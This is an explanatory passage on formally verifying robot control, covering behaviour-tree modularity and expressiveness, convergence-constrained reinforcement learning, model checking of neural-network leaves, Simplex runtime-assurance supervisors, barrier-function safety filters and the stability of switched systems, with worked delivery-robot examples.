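Engineers also need to know what happens to a proof when they change part of the tree. *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) defines a module as a group of nodes with one fixed interface to the rest of the structure. It proves that the modules of a behaviour tree are exactly its subtrees, and that changing a module in a verified structure has no wider effect than changing a single action.

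So an engineer who replaces "drive to office" with a twelve-node subtree only has to check that the subtree does what the proof assumed of the old action. But the engineer has to know what the proof assumed. A new drive module that goes twice as fast might exceed the step size in the battery proof, and the structure of the tree would not show this.

### What trees express badly

A pure behaviour tree selects its action using only the current values of its conditions. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2020) attribute a tree's predictability to this property in *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations*. An observer who has the tree and knows the current conditions can tell what the robot will do without knowing its history.

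The drawback is that pure behaviour trees cannot produce some behaviours. *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2021) proves that finite state machines can produce every behaviour that pure trees can, and more. For example, a pure tree cannot do A until it succeeds and then do B forever, because the tree goes back to A if the conditions return to what they were at the start.

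Colledanchise and Ögren, however, say that behaviour trees are at least as expressive as state machines. Both results are correct, because Colledanchise and Ögren let the tree store a variable and read it back. Each state of the machine then becomes a branch, such as "if the variable is 3, do this and set it to 5". The order of the branches no longer matters, and a reader has to reconstruct the transitions. Biggar and colleagues conclude that drawing the state machine would be clearer in such cases. *Memory nodes*, which skip children that have already succeeded, make a tree more expressive than a plain behaviour tree but less expressive than a state machine.

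For example, a robot may need to charge until its battery is full. At 50%, it should keep charging if it was charging and keep working if it was working, but the gauge reads the same in both cases. A hidden "recharging" variable would distinguish them, but it makes the robot harder to predict. Biggar and colleagues would instead put a two-state machine above the tree, where anyone can see it. The battery guard that Colledanchise and Ögren analysed avoids the variable by using the robot's position. If the robot is at the charger, it stays until the battery reaches 100%. As a result, a robot whose work takes it past the charger at 90% stops to fill up.

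Conditions in the past tense cause the same trouble. "An object has been grasped" needs memory. Replacing it with "the robot is holding an object" removes that need and also makes the robot go back for anything it drops. Some conditions, such as "the message has been sent", have no obvious present-tense version. Good play in a game is hard to encode in a tree for a different reason. A tree could play Pac-Man perfectly by listing the best move for every possible position, but it would be impossibly large, and its branches would no longer correspond to behaviours that anyone could recognise or reuse.

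Sometimes a robot must remember something to stay safe. Sprague and colleagues designed a behaviour tree for an underwater survey vehicle. On every tick, the tree checks for leaks and other faults before anything else. If it detects a leak, the vehicle drops a weight and rises. As the water pressure falls, the leak may stop, and a tree with no memory could then find nothing wrong and resume the survey. Their tree therefore sets a "mission aborted" flag that remains until someone collects the vehicle. Sprague and colleagues traced this case through the tree on paper and report no sea trial of it.

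### When an action undoes earlier progress

Informal arguments about combined behaviours can be wrong. In 1994 Nils Nilsson introduced *teleo-reactive programs*, lists of rules in which the first true condition selects the action. Even if every action eventually makes some condition higher in the list true, the program can loop without reaching its goal, because an action may first make its own condition false and so pass control to a rule further down. Nilsson had thought it easy to see that such a program must reach its goal, but Colledanchise and Ögren give this counterexample. They repair the argument by requiring each action to keep its own condition true until a higher one holds.

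Later convergence theorems for behaviour trees build on the same idea. *Continuous-Time Behavior Trees as Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2021) uses a graph with an arrow for every possible switch from one controller to another. Informally, the tree will succeed if the graph has no loops and every path ends in success.

Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, use a version from the review *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022). Number the leaves from 1 to J in the order in which the robot should progress through them. Let Ωᵢ be the set of states in which leaf i is running, and S₀ the success region of the whole tree. The *convergence set* of leaf i contains its own states, those of all later leaves, and success:

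Cᵢ = Ωᵢ ∪ Ωᵢ₊₁ ∪ … ∪ Ω_J ∪ S₀

The tree is certain to succeed in finite time if each leaf's controller keeps the state in Cᵢ and moves it out of Ωᵢ within a fixed number of steps, h. Every switch then leads to a later leaf or to success, so the whole task takes at most J × h steps.

The delivery robot's tree doesn't fit this pattern if the robot is meant to fetch another parcel after each delivery, because its behaviour then repeats in a cycle. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) points out that none of the earlier proofs it reviews covers such cycles.

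### Training leaves to preserve progress

A leaf trained by reinforcement learning on its own reward has no reason to stay in its convergence set. Rietz and colleagues saw a "move" controller drop the box it was carrying, which sent the robot back to "grasp". Their remedy is to train a second function for each leaf, a *feasibility estimator* Q(x, u). It estimates whether the robot can still remain in Cᵢ after taking action u in state x, if it acts as well as possible from then on. In simplified form,

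Q(x, u) = min( l(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) )

where l(x) is positive only inside Cᵢ, x′ is the next state and u′ is the next action. The minimum carries the worst moment of the best available future back to the present. An action therefore scores badly if it leads inevitably out of Cᵢ, even many steps later. The learner can choose only among the actions that the estimator passes, both during training and afterwards.

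Rietz and colleagues first tested this on a simulated point that had to reach a goal without entering an unsafe area. If the point moved onto a slope beside that area, it slid in whatever action it took. Under ordinary training, the goal controller drove the point into the unsafe area, the safety controller drove it out, and the cycle repeated endlessly. With the estimator, training the goal controller took about 100,000 steps and never broke the constraint, while a method that penalised violations needed about a million steps. The estimator also learned to rule out moving onto the slope.

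In the harder test, a robot with an arm had to collect and deliver items in a simulated warehouse while avoiding a forklift whose movements it could not predict. Rietz and colleagues trained its "move", "grasp" and "place" controllers separately, then ran the full tree for 1,000 episodes in an arrangement not used in training.

| How the leaves were trained | Successful episodes | Episodes in which the robot lost the item | Episodes in which it was unsafe near the forklift |
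|---|---|---|---|
| Own rewards only | 78% | 54.6% | 37.7% |
| Own rewards, constraints added afterwards | 44% | 0.2% | 34.4% |
| Penalty for undoing progress | 83% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Penalty, constraints added afterwards | 82% | 1.1% | 27.3% |
| Constraints throughout training | 93% | 0% | 19.3% |

Adding the constraints after ordinary training nearly eliminated lost items but cut the success rate from 78% to 44%. The constraints blocked behaviours that the leaves had learned. For example, a "place" controller that has learned to drop items from a height has no other way to finish once the constraints forbid this, so the robot runs out of time. Such timeouts rose from 3% to 31% of episodes.

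The last row is a good result, but it falls short of the theorem's guarantee. The theorem assumes that a controller never leaves its convergence set, but the robot broke the forklift condition in about one episode in five. A breach triggers an emergency stop and does not necessarily involve a collision. Losing no items in 1,000 episodes is strong evidence that the loss rate is below about 0.3%, though only in this simulated warehouse.

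The estimators are also learned, and Rietz and colleagues name insufficient training data as a possible weakness. They trained the first one on five million steps recorded from the unconstrained controllers. Collecting that data is harmless in a simulator, but on a real warehouse floor it would involve many dangerous encounters with forklifts.

### Checking every case by machine

A *model checker* is a program that checks every state a system can reach. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that prepares behaviour trees for model checking. The user writes the tree, a model of its surroundings and the properties the tree should have. The model checker either confirms each property or returns a counterexample, a step-by-step run in which the property fails.

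BehaVerify treats a whole tick as one step, whereas a simpler translation treats every visit to a node as a step. On a benchmark tree with 263 nodes, this cut the time to check one kind of property from 53 seconds to 0.11 seconds. BehaVerify took 2.24 seconds on a tree with 2,055 nodes, while the simpler translation had already exceeded the five-minute limit on a tree with 519 nodes.

The tool also accepts trees whose leaves use neural networks. In *table mode*, it runs the network on every possible combination of inputs and records each output in a table. The model checker then uses the table instead of the network's parameters. Each input must be a whole number between fixed limits, because a continuous sensor reading would need infinitely many rows.

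The size of the network hardly matters, but the table grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Four inputs with ten values each give 10,000 rows. The twelve range sensors on Brooks's robot Allen, each rounded to ten values, would give a trillion. For larger or continuous inputs, BehaVerify can instead translate the network's layers into equations, though Serbinowska and colleagues used only table mode in their experiments.

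Serbinowska and colleagues use the example of a drone on a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles. A network receives the drone's position and goal, and chooses one of four directions or no move. They trained two networks, one with perfect accuracy on its training data and one with 99.95%, or 5 mistakes in 10,000. The model checker confirmed that neither would ever steer the drone into an obstacle. It also checked whether the drone would always eventually reach any goal that was not inside an obstacle. The perfect network passed this check, but the other failed, with a counterexample in which the drone stopped short of its goal and repeated the same useless choice forever. The mistake did no harm in a single step, so finding it required checking the network, tree and surroundings together.

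These verdicts are exact for the grid, but they apply to a real drone only as far as the grid describes its surroundings. The model does not include gusts of wind, for example.

Serbinowska and colleagues also rebuilt a drone controller that another team had published, and found a fault in its battery handling. Because the tree used memory nodes, it could resume its low-battery branch after the battery became critical, and skip the check that should have made the drone land. The original team missed the fault because the property they wrote down did not require a battery check, not because their proof was faulty.

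### Situations the designer left out

Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, examined 31 studies to find out when ordinary behaviour trees are not enough. They sorted the reasons a robot may need to adapt into six groups: knowledge, perception, actuation, system, mission and environment. Trees are modular and react quickly, but the designer has to put each response into the tree in advance, as a condition, a fallback or a recovery branch. Ordinary trees were not enough when the robot had to restructure its behaviour while running, reason about uncertainty, reinterpret its mission or learn.

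Rostamnia and colleagues searched for work on adapting or evolving trees, so their sample over-represents researchers who had already found ordinary trees inadequate. The 31 studies can show what kinds of limits exist but not how often robot builders run into them. The team did check its findings with the studies' authors and through a questionnaire and expert interviews.

The delivery robot reaches such a limit if the recipient moves to another floor. Every condition in the tree still works, but the robot takes the parcel to an empty office. Researchers have tried generating trees from instructions, adding new kinds of node, evolving trees by trial and error, and revising them during operation. Rostamnia and colleagues found no single approach that met all the needs. The proofs hold only for the tree that somebody checked, so revising a tree during operation requires new checks. By Biggar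 and colleagues' result, each time a robot rewrites a subtree, only that subtree needs to be checked again.

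## Supervisory safety controllers: proofs that allow for an untrusted controller

The battery guard in a behaviour tree protects a robot almost regardless of the task that runs after it. Supervisory safety controllers extend this protection to a whole machine. A trusted layer monitors an untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, and replaces or corrects any command that would endanger the machine. Engineers also call this *runtime assurance*.

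The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the best-known version, the Simplex architecture. Builders of critical software sometimes have several teams write the same program independently, hoping they will make different mistakes. Sha (2001) questioned whether such diversity makes software robust, and proposed "using simplicity to control complexity". *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. The Boeing 777's flight controls similarly pair a sophisticated new control program with an older one, based on the 747's, which serves as the secondary controller.

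### Three parts and a switching rule

A Simplex controller consists of:

- an untrusted controller, which usually does the job well but comes with no guarantee
- a trusted backup, simple enough to verify, which may do little more than stop the machine
- a decision module, which checks the machine at regular intervals and determines whose command reaches the motors.

The designer first defines the set of allowed states, A. For the delivery robot, the state consists of its speed and the gap to the nearest obstacle ahead. A state is allowed if the gap is zero or more.

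A decision module that checks only whether the next state is allowed may detect a problem too late to act, because machines have inertia (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*). For example, a robot travelling at 2 m/s, 1 metre from a wall, is in an allowed state, but it needs 2 metres to stop if it brakes at 1 m/s².

The designer therefore needs a smaller set, R, the *recoverable set*. It contains the states from which the backup, if it took over and kept control, would hold the machine inside A forever. If the backup can do this from the current state, it can also do it from the state its next command leads to, so the backup never takes the machine out of R. This makes R a *control-invariant set*, a set in which every state has an available command that keeps the machine inside the set.

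Let x be the current state, u the untrusted controller's command and b(x) the backup's command. Let f(x, u, w) be the state at the next check, where w is a disturbance such as a slope in the floor. The decision module sends

- u, if f(x, u, w) lies in R for every disturbance w that the designer allows for
- b(x), otherwise.

### Why the proof needs no assumption about the untrusted controller

The proof has four steps:

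1. The machine starts in R.
2. Suppose it is in R at some check, and the decision module accepts the untrusted command. The next state is in R, because the module has just tested for this.
3. Suppose instead that the module rejects the command. The backup acts, and the next state is in R because the backup never leaves R.
4. The machine is therefore in R at the next check and, by the same argument, at every later one. All the states in R are allowed, so the machine is always in an allowed state when the module checks it.

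The untrusted command matters only in step 2, where it has already passed the test, so it could come from a well-trained network or a random number generator. Safety between checks needs a separate argument. This is easy for a robot driving forwards at a fixed obstacle, because its distance to the obstacle is smallest at the end of each interval.

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, put this reasoning into a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Their version leaves the untrusted controller's calculations unspecified, so engineers can reuse it for any controller. They have to show three things:

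- The machine starts safe, in a state where the untrusted controller may run or the backup can take over.
- Whatever the untrusted controller does between two checks, the machine stays safe and ends in such a state again.
- From any state in which it can take over, the backup keeps the machine safe.

The middle condition requires some limit on how far the machine can move between checks. In one example, a drone follows another while keeping a minimum distance, and Slagel and colleagues assume a maximum speed. This assumption concerns what the drone can physically do, not how well the controller chooses. While working on the proof, they found that they also had to limit the time between checks, which gave them a requirement for the drone's sensors.

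### When the delivery robot has to brake

Suppose the delivery robot moves at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², and its decision module checks the speed and the gap every 0.5 seconds. The module doesn't read the untrusted controller's command, so it must allow for the worst command the motors can carry out, which is to accelerate at 1 m/s² until the next check.

- Distance covered before the next check: 2 × 0.5 + ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 1.125 m
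- Speed at the next check: 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 m/s
- Distance needed to stop from that speed: 2.5² / (2 × 1) = 3.125 m
- Total: 4.25 m

The backup must take over if a check finds a gap smaller than 4.25 metres. If the sensor may overstate the gap by 0.5 metres, the threshold rises to 4.75 metres.

A designer who forgot the interval might set the threshold at 2 metres, the stopping distance from 2 m/s. With a gap of 2.1 metres, the module would let the untrusted controller continue. Half a second later the robot could be 0.975 metres from the obstacle and moving at 2.5 m/s. Even with full braking, it would hit the obstacle at about 2.1 m/s, slightly faster than it was moving when the module let it continue.

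The threshold depends heavily on the details:

| Situation | Gap at which the backup must take over |
|---|---|
| As calculated above | 4.25 m |
| Sensor may overstate the gap by 0.5 m | 4.75 m |
| Module checks every 0.1 s | 2.41 m |
| Module reads the command, which is to hold 2 m/s | 3.00 m |
| Wet floor reduces braking to 0.8 m/s² | 5.03 m |

Faster checks nearly halve the threshold without any change to the brakes, so the untrusted controller can do useful work much closer to obstacles.

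The switching-distance formula printed in Slagel and colleagues' drone example seems to contain an error. It gives 1.875 metres for a stationary leader, a top speed of 2 m/s, braking at 1 m/s² and checks every 0.5 seconds. But the follower needs 2 metres to stop from top speed even if it brakes at once, and 3 metres if it first travels for half a second at full speed. A theorem prover checks only the formula entered into it, so engineers should rederive a threshold before copying it from a paper.

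### The four assumptions

The proof assumes nothing about how the untrusted controller behaves, but it does assume four other things:

1. *The model is valid.* The machine responds to commands as f predicts, within the disturbances that the designer allowed for, and the checks happen on time.
2. *The supervisor can measure the state.* It knows the speed, the gap and anything else that matters, to within a known error.
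3. *The designer has stated correctly what is unsafe.* Every state that ought to be forbidden lies outside A.
4. *The backup works from here.* The machine starts in R, and the backup really can recover from every state that the designer has put in R.

If one of these assumptions is false, the machine can fail even when the logic is correct. For example, if the floor is wet and the supervisor still uses the 4.25 metre threshold, the robot can hit the obstacle at 1.1 m/s.

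R is easy to write down for the delivery robot, because the gap only has to be at least the stopping distance, but it can be very hard to find for more complicated machines. According to *Safe Operation Region Estimation and Certification*, classical methods for calculating such sets often rely on idealised models, struggle when the state has many dimensions and cannot formally certify learned approximations.

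### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Some supervisors are *safety filters*, which adjust a command instead of switching to a backup. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, review filters based on *control barrier functions*. A barrier function h(x) assigns a number to each state, which is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter requires

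dh/dt ≥ −k × h

where k is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and once it reaches zero it may not fall further. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (u − u_proposed)², subject to the barrier constraint and the limits of the motors.

For the delivery robot, a suitable h is the distance that would be left over after full braking, which is the gap minus v²/2, where v is the speed. The gap shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so dh/dt = −v(1 + u). The constraint then becomes

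u ≤ k × h / v − 1

With k = 1 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the filter allows the following:

| Gap | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed | Effect on a command to accelerate at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 4 m | 1 m/s² | No change |
| 4 m | 2 m | 0 | Robot holds its speed |
| 3 m | 1 m | −0.5 m/s² | Robot brakes at half strength |
| 2 m | 0 | −1 m/s² | Robot brakes fully |

This filter begins to intervene at 6 metres, whereas the Simplex supervisor does not intervene until 4.25 metres and then brakes fully. A larger k would make the filter act later and more abruptly. Full braking satisfies the constraint whenever h is zero or more, so the filter always has a permitted command. The constraint must hold continuously, but a computer recalculates the command only at intervals, so a real filter needs some extra margin.

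The speed cap described earlier (gap − 0.5) is the same kind of filter for a robot that reaches its commanded speed instantly. Its barrier function is h = gap − 0.5, again with k = 1.

For a single command the optimisation amounts to choosing the smaller of two numbers. A machine that steers and accelerates together needs a proper calculation. Jäger and colleagues explain that this is a convex quadratic program, a well-understood type of problem, if the command enters the equations of motion linearly. Otherwise it is hard to guarantee an answer in time. Several constraints may also conflict and leave no permitted command. They describe finding a valid barrier function for a nonlinear machine with limited motors as an open problem, and warn that commands can flicker near the boundary, which is known as chattering. (They were making a case for Simplex, whose backup has to meet a similar requirement.)

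### Checking a backup that nobody has verified

Ordinary Simplex requires an advance proof that the backup works from every state in which it might take over. Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex removes this requirement. Its decision module checks each of the backup's plans before relying on it, so the backup can itself be a neural network and may sometimes be wrong.

The module always stores one plan that it has found to be safe. A plan is a list of commands, and the machine repeats the last of them forever once it reaches the end. At each step:

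1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The backup writes a plan that starts with this command and then tries to bring the machine to safety.
3. The decision module uses a model of the machine to check that the whole plan is safe under every disturbance. If it is, the new plan replaces the stored one.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list.

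Suppose the delivery robot is travelling at 2 m/s with a gap of 5 metres, and the untrusted controller commands acceleration. The backup generates a plan to accelerate for one interval, brake for five and then stay still. This takes 4.25 metres, so the module accepts the plan and the robot accelerates. At the next check the gap is 3.875 metres, the speed is 2.5 m/s and the untrusted controller commands acceleration again. The new plan would need 5.875 metres, so the module rejects it and follows the rest of the stored plan. The robot brakes and stops 0.75 metres from the obstacle.

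The proof is again by induction. The stored plan is safe at the start, it stays safe when its first command is carried out and removed, and only another safe plan can replace it. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, stress that the designer has to supply only one safe plan for the starting state, which should be much easier than designing a backup that works from every state. If a check takes too long, the module abandons it and uses the stored plan. A machine whose checks often run out of time would keep falling back on old plans, and Sheikhi and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for such machines.

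A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the safety proof, but the robot would never deliver anything. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which gives conditions under which the untrusted controller keeps control: each of its commands must leave at least one safe plan available, the backup must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module must accept every safe plan. Real backups and checks may not meet these conditions, so the robot may sometimes brake unnecessarily.

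Black-Box Simplex was tested in simulation on F-16 aircraft steered by neural networks. When the networks flew the aircraft directly, two collided. With Black-Box Simplex, 15 aircraft crossed a circle in a roundabout-like manoeuvre and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. Because aircraft can't stop in mid-air, a safe plan can instead end with them flying in circles that don't intersect.

### Neural networks on real machines

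In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built Simplex controllers around neural networks for two machines. On each machine, software called a hypervisor split one computer into two isolated parts, one for the network and one for the supervisor, so that a crash or an attack on the network's side would not reach the supervisor.

One machine was a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm. Nesti and colleagues estimated the backup's recoverable set and calculated an instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated set. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network once it fell below 0.1. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control and the backup restored the pendulum's balance. The slowest round trip through the network took 3.98 of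 the 4 milliseconds available.

The supervisor tested the pendulum's current state, but the Simplex proof requires testing the predicted next state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could in principle carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. They left out the prediction because computing time was limited and they had estimated the recoverable set cautiously, and they report that this never caused a problem in their experiments. To check the estimate, they simulated states along its boundary with the model's parameters varied by 5%, and found no mistakes. These results are good evidence that the supervisor works on that pendulum, but they don't prove it.

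The other machine was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a laboratory corridor. As a laser range sensor detected obstacles closer to the rover, the supervisor capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and then stopped it. The team set these limits by experiment because the wheels slid on the smooth floor. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the supervisor ordered a stop within a tenth of a second. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover weaved from side to side, but the caps slowed it near the walls and it completed the course.

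The corridor was only 2 metres wide, so cautious side limits would have stopped the rover constantly. The team made the side limits smaller than the front ones, relying partly on the network's normal top speed of 1 m/s. This lets the rover finish its journey, but the protection then depends on the controller it is meant to guard against.

### Several backups, and a model that left out wheel slip

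Jäger and colleagues addressed a different drawback of Simplex. If a backup must handle every situation, its recoverable set may be small, and the supervisor then interrupts the untrusted controller too often. Their robot has to stay within 1 metre of a path, and how well a backup can return to the path depends on how sharply the path bends. They calculated a recoverable set for each range of bends in advance, and the decision module uses only the sets that match the path ahead. It can also choose between two backups, a slower one that recovers from more states and a faster one that usually returns to the path sooner.

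In tests of the supervisor, the untrusted controller was made to steer in the wrong direction at times. The supervisor predicted the state either one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead or further. The table gives the robot's greatest distance from the path in any run.

| Prediction | Simulation with the equations used in the proof | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
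| 1 step | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 10 steps | not tested | 0.89 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps | not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Predicting one step ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs in which the robot's motion matched the equations. The real robot did not match them exactly, which violated the first assumption, and with the same setting it ended up more than 11 metres from the path. Predicting further ahead made the supervisor act sooner, which left a margin for effects that the equations omit, such as wheel slip and motor delays.

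At 15 steps, the real robot stayed within the limit during all 70 interventions. If the interventions were independent, this rules out a failure rate above about 4%, at 95% confidence. But the team chose the number of steps by testing, so the argument that the real robot is safe depends on those tests as well as the proof.

The second backup brought a small benefit in the ideal simulation, where the untrusted controller could drift an average of 0.44 metres from the path before a backup took over, compared with 0.41 or 0.39 metres with a single backup. On the real robot at 10 steps, however, only the version with two backups broke the 1-metre limit, in 3 of 43 interventions. Jäger and colleagues traced these failures to switching directly to the faster backup.

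Finally, a neural network trained to imitate a person's driving drove the robot around an urban test track. Excluding interventions at the start and end of the track, the supervisor stepped in about once per run over three runs, for roughly a second each time, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres from the path. The supervisor's calculations took 0.03 milliseconds on average and at most 4.1 milliseconds, out of the 50 available.

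### Supervisors that have to see

So far the supervisor has received the gap as a number, but on a road or in a busy corridor, something has to detect the obstacle first. Crenshaw encountered this problem in a laboratory where computers used a camera to steer several cars, which sometimes collided. After Crenshaw applied Simplex to the vision software, it reported cars correctly at least 99% of the time in trials. The software also began to report a confidence level, so that cars could stop when their positions were uncertain. The confidence level matters because even 1% of wrong reports would break the assumption that the supervisor has the correct state.

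*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) is about self-driving cars, whose neural networks sometimes miss obstacles. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, adds a hand-written detector that uses laser range measurements. This detector is certain to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the detector's settings. More distant obstacles therefore have to be taller for detection to be certain. Engineers can use this rule to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

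The hand-written detector can't detect lane markings, so a car relying on it alone also brakes for obstacles in neighbouring lanes. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the trusted layer use the neural network's lane detection. The car then brakes for obstacles in its own lane, eases off the throttle for those in neighbouring lanes and ignores the rest. Safety standards normally prohibit a trusted layer from using such unverified information.

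The designs were tested in a driving simulator, with faults that made the network miss a stationary obstacle. Each design was run ten times in each situation.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex with learned lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

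No design hit the obstacle in the next lane. The trusted layer can also pass information to the planner. In a separate simulator, it sent the planner information about an obstacle the planner had missed, and the planner found a way past without an emergency stop in 29 of 39 runs.

Bansal and colleagues prove that using the lane detector preserves the original guarantee, which covers only faults in obstacle detection. If both detectors fail, the new design can be riskier than the old one, because the trusted layer may assign an obstacle to the wrong lane and not brake for it. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is already in danger of drifting into traffic. They also do not let the trusted layer use anything that feeds into the network's obstacle detection, since one fault could then cause errors in both layers.

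The definition of independence requires only that neither detector uses the other's output. In the experiment, both outputs came from one neural network with the same camera and laser inputs, so a dirty lens could plausibly disrupt both at once. The theorem would still be true, but it would offer no protection against that failure.

The guarantee also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, although it still holds for obstacles moving away from the car. If a person were walking towards the delivery robot at 1 m/s, the backup would have to take over at 7.25 metres instead of 4.25. In the worst case the robot takes 3 seconds to come to rest, with half a second until the next check and 2.5 seconds of braking, and the person covers 3 metres in that time.

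### Safe driving that fails the mission

A car can avoid every collision and still skip a stop, enter a forbidden area or run out of fuel. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) added these failures to those a supervisor should prevent. Their supervisor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete its mission.

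Each design was tested in 108 driving-simulator runs in which the car received faulty high-level commands. With no supervisor, the car completed its mission in about 44% of runs. An ordinary Simplex supervisor, which checked only driving safety, had the same success rate and detected none of the mission faults. The mission-level supervisor raised the rate to 73%. In a smaller test with a neural network issuing the commands, it raised the rate from 28% to 75% over 36 runs. These results illustrate the third assumption, since the ordinary supervisor met a specification that didn't include the mission.

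The mission-level supervisor still failed in 30 of its 108 runs. In all 30, the fallback controller had taken over but could not complete the mission. In 9 of them, the supervisor had also detected the mission fault late or not at all. The fallback kept to its lane and slowed down, which does not help a car that has to cross dense traffic to reach a checkpoint. To prove that the mission would succeed, Tsai and Hariri would have needed a backup that could complete the mission from every state in which it might take over, which is much harder to guarantee than stopping.

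## How sound modules can combine into unstable or stuck behaviour

The proofs for behaviour trees and supervisors all depend on conditions about how one module hands over control to another. If nobody checks those conditions, modules that each work well alone can together drive a machine away from its target or stop it permanently.

### Two stable modules that diverge together

Branicky (1995), in *Studies in Hybrid Systems*, gives a compact example. Suppose x is a robot's sideways distance from the line it should follow and y is its heading error, in convenient units. Both should settle to zero. The robot has two modules, where x′ and y′ are rates of change per second:

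- System 1: x′ = −0.1x + y, y′ = −10x − 0.1y
- System 2: x′ = −0.1x + 10y, y′ = −x − 0.1y

Under either system alone, the point (x, y) spirals clockwise into zero, and each half turn brings it about 10% closer. System 1's spiral is about three times as tall as it is wide, so a point that starts at (1, 0) swings out to a distance of 3 before it comes back. System 2's spiral is about three times as wide as it is tall.

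Now let the controller use system 1 when xy is negative and system 2 when xy is positive. Starting from (1, 0):

1. Both systems push y below zero, so xy becomes negative and system 1 takes over. The point follows x = e^(−0.1t) cos(√10 t), y = −√10 e^(−0.1t) sin(√10 t).
2. After 0.50 seconds x reaches zero, and the point is at (0, −3.01).
3. System 1 would now bring the point back in, but x turns negative, xy becomes positive and system 2 takes over. Its spiral is wide, so the point swings outwards again by the same factor of 3.01.
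4. After 0.99 seconds the point is at (−9.05, 0).

Every half turn multiplies the distance from zero by about 9. An error of one millionth grows to about 5 in seven seconds.

Other switching rules give very different results with the same two modules:

| Switching rule | Distance from zero, half a turn after (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| System 1 when xy is negative, system 2 when it is positive | 9.05 |
| System 1 above the x axis, system 2 below it | 0.905 |
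| System 2 when xy is negative, system 1 when it is positive | 0.0905 |

The last rule uses each system only while its spiral is heading inwards. Testing the modules separately would never reveal the problem with the first rule, nor would testing a fixed blend of the two, because every such blend settles. Suitable switching can also sometimes stabilise modules that are each unstable alone, as Shorten, Wirth and colleagues point out in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*.

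### Conditions that guarantee settling

A *Lyapunov function* works like a measure of leftover energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the machine moves. If a single function falls under every module, it is a *common Lyapunov function*, and the machine settles no matter when the controller switches. Conversely, a machine that settles under arbitrary switching must have a common Lyapunov function, according to *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023). Systems 1 and 2 therefore have no such function.

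*Stability of switched systems*, by Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse, gives an algebraic test for linear modules that guarantees a common function. Modules pass if, for example, running one and then the other always leads to the same place as the reverse order. In general, though, it is very hard to decide whether a switched system is stable. Shorten and colleagues review results showing that some versions of the problem are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) shows that a system can be stable under every repeating pattern and still not be stable under arbitrary switching, so trying out repeating patterns cannot settle the question.

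A less demanding condition is enough if the designer knows the switching rule. *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems* (Branicky, 1998) gives each module its own function. In the version of the theorem in Branicky's 1995 thesis, a module's function must not rise while that module is in control. Each time the module takes over, its function must also be no higher than when it last took over. The machine then stays near its target if it starts near enough, but proving that it reaches the target requires a further argument.

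In the example, V₁ = 10x² + y² and V₂ = x² + 10y² are suitable functions. Under the diverging rule, system 1 takes over at (1, 0), where V₁ = 10, and next at (−9.05, 0), where V₁ ≈ 820. This increase breaks the condition. Under the opposite rule, V₂ falls from 1 at one takeover by system 2 to about 0.008 at the next.

Branicky also analysed a controller modelled on one for the F-8 aircraft. One module follows the pilot's commands, another holds the wing's angle to the oncoming air at a limit, and a "maximum" function picks between them. Engineers had tested the stability of such controllers only by extensive simulation. Branicky proved that this one always settles when the pilot's input is zero. The proof does not cover a pilot pulling hard on the stick, which is the situation the limit is there for.

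A designer can also limit the pace of switching. A *minimum dwell time* τ keeps each module in control for at least τ seconds. In the example, V₁ and V₂ each shrink as e^(−0.2t) while their own system runs, and neither is ever more than ten times the other. A switch therefore costs at most a factor of ten, and the machine settles if each module runs long enough to recover it:

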